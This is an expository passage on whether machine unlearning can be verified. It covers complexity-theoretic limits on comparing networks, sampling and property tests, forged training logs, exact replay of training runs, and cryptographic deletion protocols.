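Three bounds have lost their support as a result: Srivastava's limit on how fast approximate unlearning can be, the 2^o(n) limit on comparing networks with n inputs, and the N^o(d) limit for networks with few inputs. They could still be true because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Froese and colleagues derived the N^o(d) limit from the problem of finding a group of nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. Their translation of that problem into network comparison is still valid, so a much faster way to compare networks would also be a much faster way to find such groups. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December 2026 that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group.

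The new algorithm makes no practical difference to verifiers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. The proofs of coNP-completeness are unaffected because they do not rely on the ETH.

### One differing input is a proof

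Suppose a provider claims that its model computes the same function as a particular retrained model, and a verifier finds an input on which the two give different outputs. The verifier can publish that input, and anyone with both models can confirm the difference by running each model on it once. If the networks take 300 numbers as input, the whole proof is those 300 numbers. It is equally convincing whether the search took years or the verifier found the input by luck.

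Because two honest retrainings can also differ, the input shows a broken promise only if the provider had promised to match that particular model.

If NP and coNP differ, agreement has no equally short proof in general, because such proofs would give every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation.

Some pairs of networks have short proofs that they compute the same function. If a provider made one network from the other by reordering the units in a hidden layer, the list of new positions is a proof. A provider can also double the weights and bias going into a unit and halve the weights coming out of it without changing the function, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). A list of the changed units is then enough. But a model retrained from fresh random weights has no such simple relation to one made by adjusting the old weights to unlearn the data.

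### Questioning a prover

A verifier who can ask questions can do more than one who only reads a proof. In 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that a powerful prover can convince a verifier that a formula has no solution. The verifier needs only polynomial time and random numbers, and does not have to trust the prover.

Take the unsolvable formula (x or y) and (not x) and (not y). Both parties first turn it into a polynomial,

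P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

If x and y are each 0 or 1, P is 1 when the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't. So the formula has no solution exactly when the four values of P add up to 0. A verifier could add four values without help, but with 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰ values to add.

The prover's task is to justify the total of 0, one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the result, g(x) = x − x².
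2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0, picks a random number for x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = −20.
3. The prover now has to justify −20, and sends the polynomial for x = 5 with y left open, h(y) = −4(5 − 4y)(1 − y).
4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −20, picks a random number for y, say 3, and calculates h(3) = −56.
5. No variables remain, so the verifier works out P(5, 3) from the formula. The result is also −56, and the verifier accepts.

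If the formula had a solution, the true g(0) + g(1) would be at least 1, so a cheating prover would have to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the false polynomial almost always has the wrong value at the random point the verifier picks. The prover then has to justify that value in the next round with another false polynomial. In the last step, the verifier computes the true value and detects that the prover's value is false.

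For 300 variables and 1,200 conditions of three literals each, the exchange takes 300 rounds. The parties do their arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, so that a nonzero number of solutions can't reduce to zero. The verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most 3,600 divided by that prime.

Interaction keeps the verifier's work small by moving the exponential work to the prover, here the provider, which can't do it either. To write down its first polynomial, the prover in general has to add up values over all settings of the other 299 variables. Comparing two networks is harder still, because translating the comparison into a formula adds variables for the digits of every intermediate value.

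Checking how a model was trained takes less computation than checking its behavior on all possible inputs. If the provider hands over its training record, the verifier can replay the training instead of comparing functions.

### Networks from ordinary training

The networks in the hardness proofs encode logical formulas, and the theorems do not show that training on photographs or text ever produces such networks. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve many practical cases of satisfiability and other NP-complete problems. Those tools do not rely on the refutation of the ETH. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the standard method those tools use.

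A verifier of deletion can't assume that the network is an ordinary one, because a dishonest provider can choose it. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, an adversary can make networks for which the check is hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case.

Exact comparison tools offer some protection against this. If a tool finishes and reports that two networks agree, the result holds regardless of who made them or why. A hostile provider can only make the tool run out of time. A regulator could treat a timeout as a failure to prove the claim and leave it to the provider to supply a model the tool can handle.

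Network size limits this approach. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues described an integer-programming method that worked well on small cases, such as a pair of classifiers for 64-pixel digit images with 84 ReLU units between them. Each unit can be on or off, so 84 units allow up to 2⁸⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Far fewer usually occur in practice, but the number can still grow quickly as networks get larger. The first version of Teuber and colleagues' own program took about 15 hours (54,390 seconds) on nine benchmark comparisons.

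Other programs use the similarity between the two networks by tracking how much the values of corresponding units can differ. They are efficient when one network is a copy of the other with rounded weights. Teuber and colleagues report that this approach slows down as the weights move apart and doesn't work for networks with different structures. It is therefore much better suited to comparing a model with its compressed copy than to comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one, which starts from new random weights.

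Programs that check a property of a single network can handle much larger networks if the region of inputs is small. In the 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, some programs proved that VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, gave the same answer under tiny changes to a particular photograph. Most units stay either on or off throughout such a small region, so the program has few combinations to consider. A behaviour check doesn't have this advantage because it covers every image.

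### Testing on random inputs

Sampling avoids the size problem by giving up on agreement for every input. Suppose two models differ on a fraction δ of inputs. One random input misses the difference with probability 1 − δ, so m independent random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − δ)^m.

To find a difference with 99% confidence, the verifier needs this probability to be at most 0.01. Taking logarithms gives

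m ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − δ).

For δ = 1/10,000, the result is 46,050 inputs. When δ is small, m is close to 4.6/δ, so finding a difference that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as many inputs. The formula does not depend on the size of the models or the number of possible inputs, so 46,050 inputs are enough for both a digit classifier and a language model.

If the verifier finds no difference, it can state that if the models disagreed on at least one input in 10,000, the test would have found a disagreement with probability 99%. This doesn't mean that the models agree with probability 99%, because that also depends on how likely a disagreement was before the test, which the test doesn't measure.

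The statement also holds only for the distribution the verifier drew the inputs from. The provider must fix its model before it learns which inputs the verifier will use. If the verifier has only black-box access, the provider must also be unable to recognise test queries, because otherwise it could answer them with a different model.

To allow for the differences between honest retrainings, a verifier could instead estimate how often the unlearned model disagrees with a retrained one, and compare that with how often two retrained models disagree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of inputs needed to estimate such a rate to within η with 99% confidence:

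m ≥ ln(200) / (2η²).

Keeping the estimate's error to at most one percentage point takes about 26,500 inputs. But the estimate can't reveal differences that affect a smaller share of inputs than its margin of error.

A memorized string is that kind of difference. Suppose the old model completes a person's private record when it receives one particular prompt of 20 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads), and a retrained model does not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length, so δ is about 10⁻⁹⁴. The 46,050 random prompts would almost certainly not include the one that reveals the record.

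Sampling from real user queries helps, but not enough. If the prompt makes up one in a billion real queries, a sample of 46,050 has about a 0.005% chance of including it. Finding it with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion queries.

If the models differed only on the record, they could therefore pass the test even if the provider had deleted nothing. A verifier who knows the record can test the models on it directly, as in membership inference, instead of waiting for it to come up.

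### Reading a sample of the weights

A verifier with white-box access can sample weights instead of inputs. The comparison remains coNP-complete even with a small tolerance in the outputs, but property testing relaxes it in a different way. A property test must accept every object that has a given property with high probability, and reject every object that is far from having it with high probability. It may give either answer for objects in between. Czumaj and Sohler (2025) applied this idea to ReLU networks in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*.

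Their simplest networks have n inputs, each 0 or 1, and one hidden layer of m units. All weights lie between −1 and 1. The network returns 1 if the weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs is positive and 0 otherwise. The property is that it returns 0 on every input. As in the previous section, comparing two networks f and g reduces to comparing the single network ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) with the zero function.

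Czumaj and Sohler prove that the problem without the relaxation is NP-hard, even with three hidden units. They use a type of reduction that may reverse the answer, so in the stricter terms used so far the problem is coNP-hard. The proof reduces from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Let W be the total of the numbers, which we can take to be even because an odd total has no equal split. Each number gets one input, which is 1 if the number goes into the first group. An extra input switches the network on. If it is 1, and the numbers in the first group add up to t, the network's final sum is

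(1 − |t − W/2|) / W.

Two of the hidden units compute the absolute value as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and the third passes on the switch. With the switch off, the final sum is never positive. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, W is 6. With the switch on, putting only the 3 in the first group gives t = 3 and a final sum of 1/6, so the network returns 1. For 1, 1 and 4, no group adds up to 3. The closest totals are 2 and 4, which give a final sum of 0, so the network returns 0 on every input.

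The partition problem is easy when the numbers are small, so this proof needs weights with many digits. The formula network from the previous section shows that simple weights can be hard too. On inputs of 0 and 1, its penalty for fractional values is always zero. The rule that only a positive final sum counts as 1 replaces its second hidden layer, so the network can return 1 exactly when

1 − sum of all v > 0,

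which means that no condition fails. One hidden layer is then enough to encode any formula.

With real inputs, Stargalla and colleagues can check networks with one hidden layer quickly, because a function that is zero everywhere can have no creases left after cancellation. That reasoning fails here for two reasons. First, each input can only be 0 or 1, and a function can be zero on all the allowed inputs and still have a crease. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 but rises to 1/2 between them. Second, Czumaj and Sohler count a negative final sum as 0, so a network whose final sum is −ReLU(x) returns 0 on every input, even though that sum has a crease and is −1 at x = 1.

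The relaxed problem is much easier. Czumaj and Sohler call a network (ε, δ)-close to the zero function if one could change at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer and get a network that returns 1 on at most a fraction δ of the 2ⁿ inputs. If this is impossible, the network is (ε, δ)-far. Their test tells networks that always return 0 from networks that are far, with error probability at most λ, and the number of weights it reads is

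O(ln²(1/ελ) / ε⁶).

This number doesn't depend on the size of the network. It doesn't depend on δ either, as long as δ is at least e^(−n/16).

The test samples inputs and hidden units at random, reads the weights that connect them, and scales the resulting small network up to the size of the full one. It subtracts a margin of εnm/16 from the final sum, tries every setting of the sampled inputs, and rejects if any setting gives a positive result.

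The proof that this works starts by showing that a far network has at least one input with a final sum above εnm/8. Suppose it had none. One could then choose about εm hidden units that raise the final sum and change their output weights to −1 and all their input weights to 1. Each unit would subtract the number of ones in the input, which is more than n/4 for nearly all inputs. The total reduction would be at least εnm/8, enough to make the network return 0 on nearly all inputs, so the network would be close, which is a contradiction. If fewer than εm units raise the sum, setting their output weights to zero is enough to make the network return 0. Sampling can detect a final sum above εnm/8 because a random sample very probably estimates it to within εnm/16.

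However, being close is a weak guarantee. Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units, ten with positive output weights and the rest with zero. It may return 1 on nearly every input. But setting those ten weights to zero would make it return 0 everywhere, so it is close for ε = 1%, and the test is allowed to accept it. The test may likewise miss a memorized record that affects the output only through a few units.

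For ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the algorithm must also sample about 720 million inputs and 74 trillion hidden units, and then try every setting of the sampled inputs. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to make the constants small, but with these constants the algorithm would read every weight of any existing network. They extend the test to any fixed number of hidden layers, but with two layers and ε = 0.1, their theorem applies only if each layer has more than ten billion units.

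Still, the weight test can detect networks that testing on random inputs would miss. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that are far from the zero function but return 1 on extremely few inputs. Finding one of those inputs by random sampling would take exponentially many tries, while the weight test rejects the network after a fixed number of reads.

A rejection by this test may be wrong, with probability up to λ, so a provider could dispute it. Czumaj and Sohler also give a test that rejects only when it has found an input on which the network returns 1, so it never rejects a network that always returns 0. The number of weights this test reads must grow at least in proportion to m, because if it reads fewer, the unread weights could still make the network always return 0.

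In all these results, each of the 2ⁿ inputs counts equally. Czumaj and Sohler also studied the case where δ is measured under an unknown distribution of inputs, from which the verifier can draw samples. They proved that, for every constant k above 1, any test must then make at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) reads. The number of reads must therefore grow with the network's size, and faster than n^0.99.

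For k = 2, their proof compares two kinds of random network. In both, half-random weights connect the inputs to some units that raise the final sum and others that lower it. The first kind returns 0 on every input, with high probability. In the second kind, the inputs form secret pairs, and both inputs in a pair have the same weights to the raising units. The unknown distribution always switches on exactly one pair. A raising unit then contributes 1 on average and a lowering unit subtracts 8/9, so the network returns 1. Without the matching weights, a raising unit would contribute only 1/2.

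The verifier can't tell the two kinds apart until it has read both members of some pair. Since the pairs are secret, that takes about √n reads, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. Using larger secret groups instead of pairs raises the bound towards n. Real models receive sentences and photographs, which are far from uniformly random bits, so the guarantee that a fixed number of reads is enough does not carry over to them.

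## Why a model's weights do not show which data trained it

Different datasets can produce the same weights, so a verifier cannot work out from the weights alone which records a model was trained on. This would be true even with unlimited computing power, when the verifier could compare two networks on every input and coNP-hardness would no longer matter. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a provider asked to delete a record could therefore hand back the old model unchanged and truthfully say that training without the record could have produced it.

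### Two batches that give the same step

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its error on a record x is ½(w − x)². The gradient, or slope of the error, is then w − x. A training step averages the gradients over a batch, multiplies the average by a learning rate, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from w. If w is 10, a batch containing the records 2 and 6 gives gradients of 8 and 4, which average 6, so w becomes 9.4. A batch containing 3 and 5 gives gradients of 7 and 5, which also average 6, so w becomes 9.4 again. If all the other steps use the same data, the two training runs have identical weights at every step, and nobody could tell from those weights whether the provider had used the record 2.

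A real gradient has one component for each weight, so two batches have to agree on many averages at once. Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches come close. Let b be the number of records in a batch and σ² the total variance of a single record's gradient. The batch average then misses the average over the whole data distribution by ε or more with probability at most

σ² / (bε²).

For σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 0.01. So with probability at least 98%, two independent batches both fall within 0.1 of the same point, and therefore within 0.2 of each other. For any fixed tolerance, the probability approaches 1 as the batches grow, even if they share no records.

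This weakens training logs as evidence. These logs record the batch and the weights (a checkpoint) at each training step, and researchers first proposed them to settle who had trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the entire log. A provider faking a deletion already has a genuine log and would only have to list other data for the steps that used the deleted record. A log that omits the record is therefore not proof of retraining, even if replaying the steps reproduces the checkpoints.

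Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm, so a provider must show that its procedure removes a record's influence and give outside auditors evidence that it ran the procedure correctly. They suggest using cryptographic proofs of computation, but add that proving which batch went into a step would not show where the batch came from.

Thudi and colleagues also say that their result invalidates approximate unlearning when the only evidence for it is that the new weights resemble retrained ones. Exact unlearning can still be defined as an equality of distributions, because that definition fixes the training program. They note that a provider could select batches so that even the distribution of checkpoints was the same with and without the record. Doing so would change the program, so the verifier must also check the rule for drawing batches.

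*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes instead that guarantees should cover what a model outputs rather than which data it used. One of its examples is an image generator that produced infringing pictures of SpongeBob although its training data, all openly licensed, contained none. A true certificate about the data would not have helped the rights holder, though it would help a patient who has withdrawn consent to the use of a medical record, because the patient objects to the use itself, whatever the model outputs.

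### How close the coincidences come

In experiments by Thudi and colleagues on a small classifier of handwritten digits, substitute batches reproduced the recorded weights to within 10⁻⁴, and to about 10⁻⁶ when the batches were large. Whether a verifier would accept such a log depends on how much error the verifier allows.

Honest replays have errors too, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors (GPUs) order additions for speed, and the order may differ between runs.

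Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the strictest standard, which allows no error. They give conditions that a verifier can check quickly at a checkpoint. If these conditions hold, no other set of records could have produced exactly that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) accept in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that this standard can be met with the original seeds, software and hardware, but consider it unrealistic without the original hardware. They measured the honest errors on models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. The table gives the largest distances between recorded and replayed weights after one step.

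| Training and replay | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Four models, 32-bit numbers, same GPU | about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Four models, 16-bit format float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three models, 16-bit format bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Digit classifier, 32-bit, different GPU | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Digit classifier, fixed order of additions, same GPU | 0 |
| Digit classifier, fixed order of additions, different GPU | about 10⁻⁶ |

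When every record in a batch had to change, the known forgeries produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit numbers and float16, and 100 times with bfloat16. When only one record in a bfloat16 batch of 100 had to change, the error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. But a forger would have to replace that record once in every pass over the data, and the size of the error varied widely during training. Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who has measured the honest errors can detect the existing forgeries.

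The threshold is still hard to set, because a verifier that measures errors of 10⁻⁸ on its own GPU and uses that as the limit would reject an honest provider that had trained on a different GPU model.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion by mathematics. They prove that the volume of possible records whose gradient matches a given one to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

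ε^((d−r)/2),

where d is the number of values in a record and r counts the directions in which changing the record hardly affects the gradient. For a 64-pixel image and r = 2, their value for linear regression, the exponent is 31. A tolerance ten times tighter then cuts the bound by a factor of 10³¹. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need untypical data, which statistical tests on the batches could detect.

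This doesn't contradict the theorem about large batches, because Thudi and colleagues let the batch grow at a fixed tolerance, while Dixit and colleagues tighten the tolerance for a fixed batch.

However, no error tolerance is strict enough to help with duplicates. If two people contributed identical records, replaying a log that lists one person's record in place of the other's produces no error. The numerical defences also need the log, because a verifier who has only the final weights has no steps to replay.

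### One model, two correct deletions

If several datasets lead to the same model, the correct result of a deletion may depend on which of them the provider used. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study forget-only methods, which receive only the trained model and the forget set. In one of their examples, training sets the threshold to the smallest positive example. The positive examples 3, 4 and 20 give a threshold of 3, and so do 3, 19 and 20. After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 4 for the first dataset and 19 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same input in both cases, a threshold of 3 and a request to delete 3, so its output has the same distribution in both and can't be exact for both datasets.

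Approximate deletion has the same problem. If N datasets produce the same model but require N clearly different results after deletion, the method must give at least one of those results a probability of 1/N or less, even though the correct result for each dataset should be nearly certain. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes, the correct results can be arbitrarily far apart. Radić and colleagues prove that no useful forget-only method for it can satisfy one finite bound on all datasets.

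The result depends on the training program, since a model that stored its entire dataset would always contain enough information to carry out a deletion. Radić and colleagues calculate that a threshold model trained ordinarily on n examples drawn from N possible values keeps about log(N/n) bits of information about the data. To support every deletion of up to m examples, where m is at most n/2, the model needs on the order of m·log(N/n) bits. For a million possible values, 1,000 examples and up to 100 deletions, that is about 10 bits compared with on the order of 1,000. A provider can avoid the problem by keeping the retain set and using it for the deletion.

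### Many models fit the retain set

Large networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings of the weights fit the same data perfectly.

Honest retraining without the forget set can return exactly the old weights, as a model with two weights shows. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The retain set is one record, with input (1, 1) and answer 2, and the forget set is another, with input (1, 0) and answer 2. Training on both gives the weights (2, 0). The retain record alone requires only that w₁ + w₂ = 2, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. Gradient descent on that record changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), but if it starts from (1, −1), it ends at (2, 0), the same weights as training on both records.

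In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) note that when the old model fits both the retain set and the forget set perfectly, it meets any definition of unlearning that accepts every model with the lowest error on the retain set. The gradients of its error are also zero on both sets, so an unlearning step built only from those gradients leaves the weights unchanged, apart from any noise it adds.

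They address this by defining the correct result as the simplest model that fits the retain set. If the simplest model is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, the correct result in the example is (1, 1), with a sum of 2 instead of 4. This makes the correct result unique, but honest retraining from random starting weights may not reach it.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much honest retrainings of a language model can differ. They taught invented facts to nine small models (360 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and built reference models by repeating the training without the facts in the forget set. When they rebuilt the references independently, the log-probability of a fact shifted by up to 0.93 at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In one family of models the figure was 2.92, a factor of about 18. Yang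 and Yeung therefore call a reference model "one realization of retraining, not a unique counterfactual".

They also tried a certificate with fixed thresholds for damage to the retained knowledge, but even the retrained reference failed it in 44 of 45 cases. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that the measured success of unlearning methods can also depend on the seed used to train the original model, although many comparisons use only one trained model.

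### The order of training

Developers usually train language models in stages, each with its own data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of the stages affects later unlearning. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets, one per stage: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They trained four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three stages in the same order. Then they unlearned the refusals from every version in the same way.

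Without the refusals, all four versions have the same three training stages in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would produce the same model in each case, apart from random variation. Successful unlearning should therefore have made the four versions converge.

Yu and colleagues tried three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the error on the forget set, while NPO and SimNPO use modified versions of that error. After one pass over the forget set, the effect on GSM8K accuracy varied by over 20 percentage points depending on the training order, even in the largest models. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 22.5 points when the refusals had come third in training and raised it by 5.9 points when they had come first.

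Recent training was the hardest to undo. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had trained on them first, but by only 2.9 when it had trained on them last. Forgetting was slowest for the data used last in training in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

The order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer weakened another. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two wordings of the same unwanted answers and a refusal, in six different orders, and then unlearned one wording. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, while both did in the other two.

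For linear regression, they prove that the versions must move apart. The reason is visible with one weight and one forget record, whose error is (w − y)². A step of gradient ascent with step size η changes w to

w + 2η(w − y).

If two models start with different weights w and w′, subtracting one update from the other cancels the term with y, so each step multiplies the difference between the models by 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05, 50 steps multiply it by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. After enough steps, at most one of the two can be close to the retrained model.

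These results apply to methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set and no information about the order of training. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as by splitting the data into shards, and certified procedures that need more access to the data or the model. The results also don't cover full retraining, which discards the old weights along with any effect the training order had on them. A provider normally knows its own training history, so it could use a method that takes the order into account.

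*When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) studies a different kind of order, the sequence in which a provider carries out several deletion requests, starting from one fixed trained model.

### What observation can miss

A verifier with both the old and new models can compare their responses for signs of the deletion. To examine how much this can reveal, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one record at a time so that every deletion was genuine (*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*). A membership inference test did better than chance on average but still missed many of the deletions at the permitted rate of false alarms. For 7.8% of the records, it detected the deletion only when it used information from inside the network that does not affect the final layer's output.

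A synthetic task shows how a test can miss a real deletion. The training data contain every combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes once, and the model learns to generate such combinations. Without the red circle in its training data, the model generates slightly fewer red items and slightly fewer circles, but it would also generate fewer red items if the red triangle were missing instead. Luo and colleagues drew 1,020 outputs for each test. Counting the combinations in these outputs identified all 256 deletions, while counting colours and shapes separately could not reliably identify any of them.

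They then used the second evaluator to judge unlearning methods. Retraining passed for every record in tasks with 16, 64 and 256 combinations. The best approximate method passed for 97.9% of records with 16 combinations, 29.2% with 64 and 16.5% with 256. Most failures occurred because the methods also disturbed the retained combinations. Longer unlearning helped, and after 800 updates five of 28 configurations passed for all 256 combinations.

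Luo and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much an evaluator has to measure. Suppose it turns each pair of old and new models into d numbers, and computes a score for each of n records as a weighted sum of those numbers. Each score should be high if its own record is missing, and at most a fraction ρ as high if a different record is missing. Then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

If the score must be exactly zero for other deletions, ρ is 0 and the evaluator needs n numbers, one for each record. For ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 records, it needs at least 91. A second bound shows that for a fixed ρ below one half, the count needed grows at least in proportion to log n. Both bounds apply only to scores that are weighted sums.

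Requests that name several records are harder to check because the provider may have deleted only some of them. Luo and colleagues studied all 120 possible requests to delete two of 16 records. For each request, they looked for a score that stayed below a quarter of its full value for any deletion other than the requested one. Such a score existed for all 120 requests when the other deletions involved only two unrelated records, but for none when they added deletions that removed just one of the two requested records. A score that responds to only one requested record can pass every comparison with unrelated deletions, so an evaluator also has to test it on models retrained with only part of the forget set removed.

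## Proving that the deletion procedure was run

A verifier who has the provider's full training record can rerun the deletion and compare the result with the provider's weights. The hardness theorems don't apply to this check, because once the data, code, random seed and order of batches are fixed, there is only one computation to repeat. Repeating it takes about as long as the provider's own training.

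The remaining difficulties are practical. Retraining a large model is expensive, and the record is confidential. The same program can produce different weights on different machines, and a dishonest provider can hand over a false record.

Replaying a random sample of steps between saved checkpoints would take less compute, but it is a poor way to check deletion. A training run normally uses each record once per pass over the data. If a pass has 1,266 steps and the verifier replays 50 of them, the chance of replaying the step that used the deleted record is 4%.

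### Replaying a logged run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested whether a replay can reproduce a language model exactly. The experiments continued training three published models, Pythia 160M, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, each on a single GPU. For every small batch, the training program logged the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and the identifiers of the examples.

To delete examples, the program returns to the last checkpoint saved before their first use. It then repeats the rest of the run on a copy of the data without them. Wherever the log lists a deleted example, the program inserts a dummy with weight zero and keeps everything else the same.

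In the largest test, Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of 20,256 examples. All 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model matched those from a separate reference run bit for bit, and so did the optimizer state (the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight). The two runs shared most of their code, so the match doesn't rule out an error in that code.

"Retraining" can mean leaving gaps in the batches where the deleted examples were, or packing the remaining examples into full batches, which changes the number of steps. With Pythia 160M, the two methods gave different weights in all four deletions tested.

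The replay meets the definition of exact unlearning if the reference program leaves the same gaps and the deletion request doesn't depend on the random seed. Each possible model is then as likely as it would be after retraining with a fresh seed. A person who asks for deletion because the model reproduced their record breaks the second condition, since the seed may have influenced whether the model reproduced it. Retraining with a new seed avoids this problem, but then the provider can't reuse any checkpoint.

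Replay also saves less time than one might expect. If training makes one pass in random order and the request covers m examples, the provider must on average repeat about

m / (m + 1)

of the run, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. With five passes, a single example first appears halfway through the first pass on average, so the provider repeats 90% of the run. Deleting the random 5% from Pythia 2.8B took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

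### How rounding breaks a replay

The rounding errors that depend on the order of additions grow over a training run. One error slightly changes a weight, the program computes the next gradient from the changed weight, and after a few steps most of the saved model file is different. A verifier who compares hashes (short fingerprints of the files) learns only that the files differ, not by how much.

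Abdullah X also tried dropping the deleted rows from each batch instead of replacing them with dummies. The training program adds up the errors of the examples, so in theory a missing row has the same effect as a dummy with weight zero. But dropping rows changes the shape of the batch, which can change how a GPU splits up its sums and how the program uses its random numbers. The final weights differed from those of the reference run in all four deletions, by Euclidean distances of 0.33 to 3.24.

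Exact replay needs the same GPU model, software versions and number format. The program must also switch off the automatic search for the fastest arithmetic routine, because the search can produce a different choice on each run. Abdullah X did not test training on several GPUs, where results can also vary with the order in which partial sums arrive, and developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs.

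A verifier can accept small errors instead, but must then choose a tolerance that allows for hardware differences and still rejects forged logs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need a tolerance. The provider computes with more digits than it needs, rounds the results, and logs which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor with a different GPU follows the same rounding decisions and gets identical weights. The method worked for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights.

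### Protecting the log

For Pythia 2.8B, the log took up 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of the size of one 11.1 GB checkpoint. Checkpoints take up most of the storage, because the provider has to keep one from before the first use of any record it may have to delete.

Abdullah X protected the log against accidental damage, but a provider that controls both the log and its checksums can rewrite both. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. In a chain, the hash of each log entry also covers the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry. If the provider gives the last hash to an outsider when training ends, it can't later remove an entry unnoticed. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the 20,256 entries adds only 0.65 MB.

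The chain cannot show that the entries were true when the provider wrote them. It also keeps the identifiers of deleted records, and those identifiers may be personal data. Abdullah X suggests replacing them with pseudonyms that only the holder of a secret key can link to a person.

### A proof that hides the data

Replay requires the provider to show someone the data. The provider can avoid this by using a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a stated computation was carried out correctly. It publishes hashes of the dataset and the model, then proves that it knows a dataset and a model with these hashes, and that running the training program on that dataset produces that model.

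To do this, the provider writes the whole computation as a list of equations between numbers, called constraints. Many proof systems then use the same polynomial exchange that lets a prover show that a formula has no solution. The sum checked in the exchange here has about one term per constraint, so the work grows with the length of the training run instead of exponentially. The provider derives the verifier's random numbers from a hash of its own messages, so the two don't need to interact.

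Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues turned this into a protocol for deletion in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (SaTML 2025). The provider and its users first agree on three programs: one that sets the starting weights, one that trains and one that unlearns. They also agree on a seed that determines all random numbers.

1. **Start.** The provider commits to four things by publishing their hashes: the model, the information it needs for later updates, a list of training records and a list of deleted records. Both lists are empty. It proves that the model came from the agreed starting program.
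2. **Training.** Users send in records, and the provider gives each one a unique identifier. After training, it publishes new hashes. It proves that the new model came from running the agreed program on these records, that the list of deleted records hasn't changed, and that no record is on both lists.
3. **Deletion.** The provider runs the agreed unlearning program and moves the records from the training list to the deleted list. It proves that it did both.
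4. **Absence.** Each person who asked for a deletion receives a proof that their record is on the deleted list. Since no record can be on both lists, it is not on the training list.
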